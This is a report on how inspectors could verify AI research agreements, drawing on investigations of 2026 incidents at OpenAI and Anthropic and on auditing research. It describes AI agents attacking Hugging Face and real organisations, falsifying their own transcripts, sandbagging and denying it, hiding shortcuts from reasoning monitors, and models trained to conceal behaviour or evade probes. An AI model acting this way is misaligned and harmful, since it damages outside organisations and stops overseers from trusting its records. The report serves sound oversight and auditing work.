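Journalists who questioned OpenAI learned little at first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a press event on 23 July because the company was still investigating. A week later OpenAI let in three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment.

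*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were running an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

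The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had not redacted, and 1.2 million message board entries, most of them fragments of files. They used the agents' written reasoning to look for motives as well as actions. If that reasoning reflects the agents' actual motives, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out on the first evening.

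OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' deeper break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The alert of 27 June fell within the period, but none of the questions covered how staff had responded to it.

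Nearly all the evidence came from the last week of the period. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July. For the rest of the time before the rebuild, they had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

### What the staff could add

Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. They had asked to meet people who were investigating the incident, so the interviews were more like one investigator consulting another than like questioning a weapons scientist about his own work. They asked how the researchers interpreted the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put together the data.

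Some of the answers would have been hard to get from the transcripts. Several researchers said the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period under investigation. Another explained that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings. This might be why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board, but the investigators could not pursue it because the agreed questions did not cover training.

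The questions about data were at least as important. On the first visit the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 when they asked for more. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators later estimated that the collection held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and put the share at about 30 per cent. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym agent whose transcript mentioned the main message board, and found about 1,200 transcripts.

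The investigators then tested whether the new collection was complete by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six, but could not trace the last one. Based on this sample, the true share of untraceable messages could plausibly be as high as 5 per cent, so the collection covered nearly all the agents involved. It was missing some of their actions because many transcripts had gaps.

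This check works because a missing transcript would leave a message that no transcript shows an agent writing. It resembles the IAEA's comparison of machines in Iraq with the manufacturers' sales records, but here both sets of records came from the same company. The agents had also regained administrator control of Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed many messages, but could not rule it out.

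Some questions remained for staff to answer. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including most of the leading coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspected that something outside the agents had shut them down, but did not know what. An engineer may have wanted the machines for another job, but an inspector would still want to ask whoever managed them, if only to rule out that someone had noticed the attack a week before OpenAI said it did.

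### Transcripts that agents had altered

With the fuller collection, the investigators found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of their own transcripts, about 7 per cent. In these, an agent had made the record show one action while the computer carried out another, or had changed the result. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests. The investigators say they may have missed more skilful falsification, which would be harder to spot.

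The agents' reasoning suggests that they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer they had imagined, rather than people. Either way, an inspector would have a problem, because hashes of the transcripts would expose later changes but not an entry that an agent had falsified as the system recorded it.

The two reports, published on the same day, appear to conflict on whether the agents succeeded in manipulating records of their actions. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to do this, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI was referring to attempts to erase earlier entries, none of which seem to have succeeded. An engineer who runs the logging system could probably settle this in a few minutes.

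The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 of computing and produced well over a thousand pages. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One reported that an attacking agent had tried to change Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking label, but did not make clear that this was malicious.

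GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They spot-checked its work but acknowledge that they relied on it heavily. Inspectors who use AI agents to read transcripts may therefore end up like the researchers they interview, with a plausible summary and only partial knowledge of what it is based on.

One search for agents that had tried to warn a person about the cheating or the attack found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. Inspectors should not count on agents to report violations unless developers have trained them to.

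### Anthropic's first account and its correction

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began to check its own cybersecurity tests and stopped running them. It found three incidents the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

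An outside company, Irregular, supplied the tests. In each one, Claude had a fictional target and had to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic said in its instructions that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In another, it attacked a series of outside computers and stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

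Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed a break-in. An inspector could have questioned all of these people in June, received honest answers and still learned nothing about the attacks, because the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had checked.

Staff were more useful for explaining the error behind the attacks. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. To find out how the misunderstanding arose, an inspector could question people at the two companies separately about what each company had expected the other to set up, and compare their answers with the contract and the emails.

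The July account was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic had previously dated the earliest incidents to April. In its later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had used an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

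Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The results did not cover another incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

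Finding the four known incidents again was a weak test of the new search, because a search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew about those four when it designed the search, so the search may have been better at finding them than at finding unfamiliar ones.

The July account had the same weakness as an incomplete declaration. Its total of three depended on which transcripts Anthropic had decided to search, and an outsider could not have detected the omission from the total. Inspectors who receive such an account should ask how many transcripts exist, which ones the company left out, and how it tested the search. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts raised similar questions, although the company chose them in good faith to show the intrusion.

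Anthropic otherwise behaved very differently from Iraq. Iraq tended to admit what it thought inspectors already knew, while Anthropic reported attacks that no outsider had connected to it and corrected its account within six weeks. But METR was about to receive transcripts from these tests and might have found the fourth incident itself. Anthropic went back to its records because it expected outside scrutiny, and it found the gap before the investigators had begun.

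Anthropic also changed its explanation of the first three incidents, which shows that a declaration can list the right events but explain them badly. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written.

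### Interviews that depend on permission

METR's agreement to investigate the Anthropic incidents is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lasts for eight weeks, with the option to extend it. METR will also have access to Anthropic's employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. This removes one innocent reason for them to stay silent about a secret project, though they might still worry about embarrassing a manager.

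METR had interviewed key Anthropic employees before, for a 2025 review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which also drew on internal documents and written answers. The company can still limit what the public learns from such work. In METR's October 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Similarly, OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues quote only thirty passages of its agents' raw reasoning and made them paraphrase the rest.

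Outside investigators who need an invitation also have to consider whether they will be invited back. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the project. For instance, it offered participating companies a "silent exit". An inspectorate backed by a treaty would have less need to make such concessions.

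On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR, for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the arrangement falls short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. With that access, an assessor might have heard about the June alert directly from the responders.

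### Questions the companies have to answer

Governments can demand answers that METR and Redwood could only request. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence, to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

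The FTC is investigating whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. Executives are suitable witnesses on that question because they can say what they knew when they approved a public statement about safety. But an executive who first heard about an alert in a briefing three weeks later cannot explain why someone let the run continue. To find that out, the agency would have to question the staff who were on call.

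Compulsion may also make witnesses more guarded. The nine researchers at OpenAI were helping outside colleagues understand a strange event, whereas a witness before a regulator has to consider the consequences of each answer. The witness will probably bring a lawyer, and if the employer is paying for that lawyer, the witness may have some of the same worries as an Iraqi scientist with a minder in the room, though without the physical danger.

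Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

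It is unclear how far these powers extend. Both companies' incidents happened during internal tests, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. The Next Web reported, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. An agreement restricting AI research would be of little use if inspectors had no authority over models that a company keeps for internal use.

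Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives it incomplete information. This gives companies a reason to search their records thoroughly. But if Anthropic had sent its July account to the Commission as a formal answer, the missing incident might have exposed it to a fine, and a cautious company would have waited until September to report anything. Regulators could avoid this delay by asking for a quick first account, with a list of what the company has not yet searched, and penalising only gaps that it fails to correct by a set date.

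### What the investigators owed to cooperation

Both companies had kept their transcripts and were willing to search them. OpenAI supplied the message board, explained how it had chosen the data, and raised the limit on the investigators' use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. Even so, assembling a nearly complete collection took three visits, and system resets had erased the records of an estimated 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they joined the message board. A government or company hiding banned research could have deleted the transcripts, or chosen dates that left out the most revealing week.

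OpenAI could not have deleted Hugging Face's records. Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so an outside inspector could have asked about a specific date, a server address and a set of stolen credentials. A secret training experiment that stayed inside the developer's own data centre would leave no such evidence with anyone else.

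## Questioning the model itself

The model used in a secret research project may still exist after the laboratory has deleted the transcripts and the staff have forgotten the details. Inspectors could run a copy and question it, and unlike a human scientist, it has no family that a government could threaten over its answers. The usefulness of those answers would depend on whether inspectors want to learn what the model can do, what its developer trained it on or for, or what it did in a particular past run.

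### Asking about a past run

Suppose the inspector who interviewed Ana in September also questions the model behind her agents. Unless the agents kept notes, a fresh copy of the model has no record of the March run or the 150 methods. It may still give a detailed answer, because a language model can write a plausible account of what agents usually try. The inspector could mistake that account for a memory of the run.

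If the laboratory kept the March transcript, the inspector could give it to a copy of the model and ask why the agents had made their choices. The copy would only be interpreting the transcript, as any other reader would. Inspectors could learn more by examining the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The same weights and text produce almost the same activations every time. Unlike someone interviewing a centrifuge engineer, inspectors could therefore recreate what the March model was calculating when it chose one method over another, by running the March transcript through it again.

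To question a model, inspectors need the exact model and a genuine, complete transcript. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators also could not query the unreleased model that did most of the damage. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that, according to OpenAI, its own researchers could not query it either. An agreement could require laboratories to keep old versions of their models, which would take up little storage.

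Inspectors could also put the model in a similar situation and watch what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For instance, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. If a model misbehaves at that rate, about 21 per cent, a set of ten repeat tests would show no misbehaviour about one time in ten. Even many repeats would show only how the model tends to behave, not what it did in the run under investigation.

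Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested.

### Testing what the model can do

Inspectors have less need to rely on what a model reports about its abilities, because they can test it. To find out how quickly Ana's company could repeat its research, they could give the model her original instructions and see whether it finds a similar method. Success would be strong evidence that the company could repeat the work, but failure would be much weaker evidence that it couldn't, since the inspectors might have given the model too little time or the wrong tools, or the model might be deliberately underperforming.

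Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. OpenAI's model o3 did this on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it when asked. Outsiders who can only send messages to a model have trouble detecting sandbagging, because a strong model imitating a weak one gives the same answers the weak one would. In the experiments in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), this access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

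Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. Henry describes how Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80 scenarios it said it suspected a test. The researchers then altered its activations to suppress signs of that suspicion. Under most alterations the model misbehaved in 0 to 5 per cent of cases, and under some in up to 8 or 9 per cent. Random alterations had no such effect. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and does not take the result as evidence of scheming. Under either explanation, good behaviour during an inspector's visit is weak evidence of good behaviour the week before.

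### Games with a planted secret

To learn what a developer trained a model for, inspectors may have to search without knowing what they are looking for. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one group uses training to hide something in a model and another tries to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with it, did not. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but the result is unsurprising, since training data may contain explicit descriptions of the objective.

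Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used a smaller AI model to audit models they had trained to keep three kinds of secret. The first model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The second obeyed coded instructions without revealing them. The third gave advice suited to the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender.

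The best technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, since its training to keep the secret applied mainly to its own replies. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the coded instructions and on gender, where a random guess would be right half the time. The secret word was harder to extract because the training had suppressed that word, but asking for it in another language helped.

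Reading the models' activations also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves nothing to find in the activations. In an early version of the experiment, reading activations looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word because the narrow training had left obvious traces. The researchers corrected this by mixing ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data. A secret acquired over months of ordinary training might be even harder to find.

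Writing the start of the model's reply is also an extreme form of leading question, like Ekeus's suggestion to Hussein Kamel that there had been 25 missile warheads. A model that has to continue the words "My secret is" will produce something whether or not it has a secret. Every model that Cywiński and colleagues trained had one, so their success rates don't measure how often a model without a secret would make one up.

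### Fifty-six coached models

*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), is a much larger test. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or praising only Anthropic's researchers.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model either on sample conversations or on 40,000 invented documents describing it. At first, many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore used an automated interrogator to draw out admissions, edited them out of the replies, and trained the models on the edited replies. In a tougher variant, the training also penalised the original admissions. This is much like how a laboratory would coach a model before an inspection.

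The investigator was an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it had to list ten predictions, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools:

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many unfinished texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
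| Conversation, plus many user messages for the model to write | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many replies with the beginning already written | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus altered activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools worked from outside the model and used a second AI model to write many different prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with conversation alone. In one success, the investigator was examining the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers. When it had such a model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a lead.

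These averages combine models with very different results. Across all tools, investigations succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time against models trained on documents with the milder coaching. Against models trained on conversations with the tougher coaching, they succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time, and no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain conversation. A laboratory preparing for inspectors would choose the coaching that worked best, so the lower figure is the better guide for an inspector. However, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

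False alarms are a bigger problem for inspectors than for researchers. A run could count as a success even if it included nine wrong predictions, but a government could hardly accuse another of ten violations in the hope that one was real. Since every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, the success rates do not show how often the investigator would flag a harmless one. Altering activations to encourage honesty made some models report faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false reports.

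A newer method did better on some of these models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first tested 13 of them and found that only seven reliably showed their supposed behaviour. Retraining a limited number of parameters then exposed the hidden behaviour in all seven. A method that works on two models in three would still succeed on all seven about 6 per cent of the time, so the true success rate could be much lower. Inspectors would also need permission to retrain a copy of the model, and a government would probably be slower to allow that than a conversation with it.

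These experiments all concern behaviour, but an agreement on AI research might ban a training method. If Ana's company saved computing power by changing the order of its training data, the finished model might behave like any other, and questioning it may reveal nothing about the change. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a somewhat more relevant study by Minder and colleagues (2025), in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. This agent was significantly better at inferring the subject of that training than agents that only asked questions. Inspectors would need both versions of the model to do this, and would still learn more about what the model was trained on than about how it was trained.

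### How far to trust written reasoning

Current models usually write out some of their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is often the best evidence of motive in a transcript, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful ways to monitor AI systems could degrade as the technology develops.

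Developers can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning misleading. Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, it mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

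Inspectors who rely on transcripts should therefore ask the laboratory's staff whether any part of the training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. The engineers who set up the training should be able to answer without understanding the agents' later research. Inspectors could check the answer against the training code, but Google applied its penalty by mistake, and honest engineers may not know about a similar mistake of their own.

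### Turning activations into answers

If a model's written reasoning is incomplete, inspectors might want to read its activations instead. Researchers have recently built tools that describe activations in ordinary language. One kind is the activation oracle, a second language model that answers questions about the first. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the researchers run text through the model under investigation, copy its activations at chosen points, and insert them into an early layer of the oracle next to a written question, such as what the model was about to say. They train the oracle on examples with known answers, including questions about hidden instructions given to the first model.

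An oracle might help show whether a model has recognised a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers copied activations from three depths of a model and asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in an evaluation or in real use. They asked twice, reversing the order of the options, in case the oracle tended to choose the last one.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented answers and vagueness among the main faults of oracles. An oracle may also reconstruct the words that the first model was reading and base its answer on those, which adds nothing to the transcript. Four design changes made oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence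 is a poor guide to whether it is right. Researchers get fewer invented answers if they ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree.

In *AuditBench*, oracles were sometimes very useful. With one of the models biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle, but in only one of 16 through conversation alone. But on models with the tougher coaching, tools that read or altered activations lowered the investigator's success rate by between three and four percentage points on average.

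Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve another tool, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through a calculation, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also turned from trying to explain models completely towards nearer-term safety work, as Google DeepMind's team did a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Google DeepMind's team wrote then that most existing methods struggled with large models doing long tasks in complex environments, and delegated research fits that description.

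A laboratory that wanted to deceive inspectors could make these tools even less reliable. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues on probes, small programs trained to recognise a particular concept in a model's activations. The researchers made a model evade a probe every time, but only when they had access to the probe or controlled the model's training. An inspected laboratory always controls the training. Inspectors would therefore have to keep their probes secret or build new ones for each visit.

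### A witness that inspectors can copy

Inspectors in Iraq revealed something with every question, and officials fitted later answers to what they thought the inspectors knew. Inspectors with a copy of a laboratory's model could avoid this by running it on a computer that the laboratory could not observe. They could ask a thousand questions and reset the model after each one, so that neither the model nor the laboratory learned anything from the earlier questions. They could also repeat a question, changing one detail at a time to see which ones affected the answer.

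Questioning a hundred copies of a model amounts to questioning one witness. When the IAEA compared what several Iraqi engineers had said about a centrifuge, each had his own memories, even if the government had briefed them all. Copies of a model share the same weights, so any false answer the developer has trained into one will be in all of them. Agreement among the copies therefore helps rule out random invention, but not coaching.

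Coaching a model is also easier than coaching a scientist. Taha had to maintain her cover story under questioning for years. *AuditBench* trained the concealment into a small set of additional weights, then added these to the model. A laboratory that had prepared the training data in advance could probably do the same within the 24 hours' notice in MIRI's draft treaty. It could also give inspectors a different model and say it was the one they had asked for.

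### Proof that it is the same model

Inspectors could catch a late substitution if the laboratory had given them a hash of the model's weights when it first used the model for research, as it might for transcripts. Any later coaching would change the weights, so the hash would no longer match. But checking the hash requires reading the whole file, and a laboratory would be reluctant to give a foreign inspector access to its most valuable secret.

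Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a cryptographic prototype that lets a developer commit to a particular set of weights and later prove that those weights produced a given reply, without showing them to the person checking the proof. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

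In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports timings for a model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model. After that, a single H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second, and checking the proof of a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Proving a million tokens of interview answers would take one chip about two and a half hours, which is practical for an inspection.

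Proving every reply in a laboratory's everyday research would take about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally. Inspectors could instead ask for proofs of randomly chosen replies. Proving one in a thousand would add about 7 per cent to the laboratory's computing, but it would about 95 per cent of the time miss a short project in which an undeclared model wrote 50 replies.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lighter method, in which the operator stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations during a run. A checker can later run the same text through the declared model and see whether the fingerprints match closely enough. This would reveal a modified model, but the checker needs the model's weights, so the laboratory would have to trust the checker with them.

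For a past run, inspectors would need a commitment to the weights and a hash of the transcript, both made at the time of the run, and a proof or fingerprint linking the two. Without these, a proof from September would confirm that a certain model had answered the inspector's questions, but a different model might have worked for Ana in March. No such proof could rule out a second model that the laboratory had never registered. To look for one, inspectors would have to go back to the records of chips and electricity, and to the people who managed them.

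### Models trained to report violations

A model could report banned research as soon as someone assigned it the work, without waiting for inspectors to ask. Baker and colleagues suggested that developers could train AI systems working as engineers to do this. It would make up for some of the human witnesses that automation removes, since every agent on a project would be a potential informant and none would need asylum, as a human informant might.

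Without such training, agents may stay silent, as Wijk and colleagues found in the Hugging Face attack. False reports would also be a problem. In a collection of about 481 million transcripts, the size of the one in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one false report per million transcripts would produce about 480, and one per ten thousand would produce about 48,000. Inspectors could manage 480 if each report pointed to a transcript they could read.

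A model might also misjudge what it sees. An agent that receives one small part of a project may be unable to tell whether the whole is legal, just as a technician at Al Hakam might not have known what was growing in the fermenters. Claude attacked real companies in 2026 after being told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, and an agent with similar instructions might dismiss a real violation as an exercise. Inspectors could measure both kinds of error by giving the model both staged violations and ordinary work, although a model that recognised the staging might report more faithfully in the test than elsewhere.

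The agents' reports also have to reach someone outside the laboratory. If the laboratory cut its agents off from the internet, as it should for security anyway, every report would pass through computers it controls. An agreement could require a sealed log that only inspectors could open, with regular test reports to confirm that the log works.

A laboratory that intended to cheat could avoid all this by training the model to stop reporting violations, or by using a model with downloadable weights that was never trained to report them. The three officials with a dozen chips in a rented office would surely do one or the other. Reporting models would be more useful in a laboratory whose leaders meant to keep the agreement but could not watch everyone. They might detect an ambitious researcher, or another agent, trying a banned method overnight.
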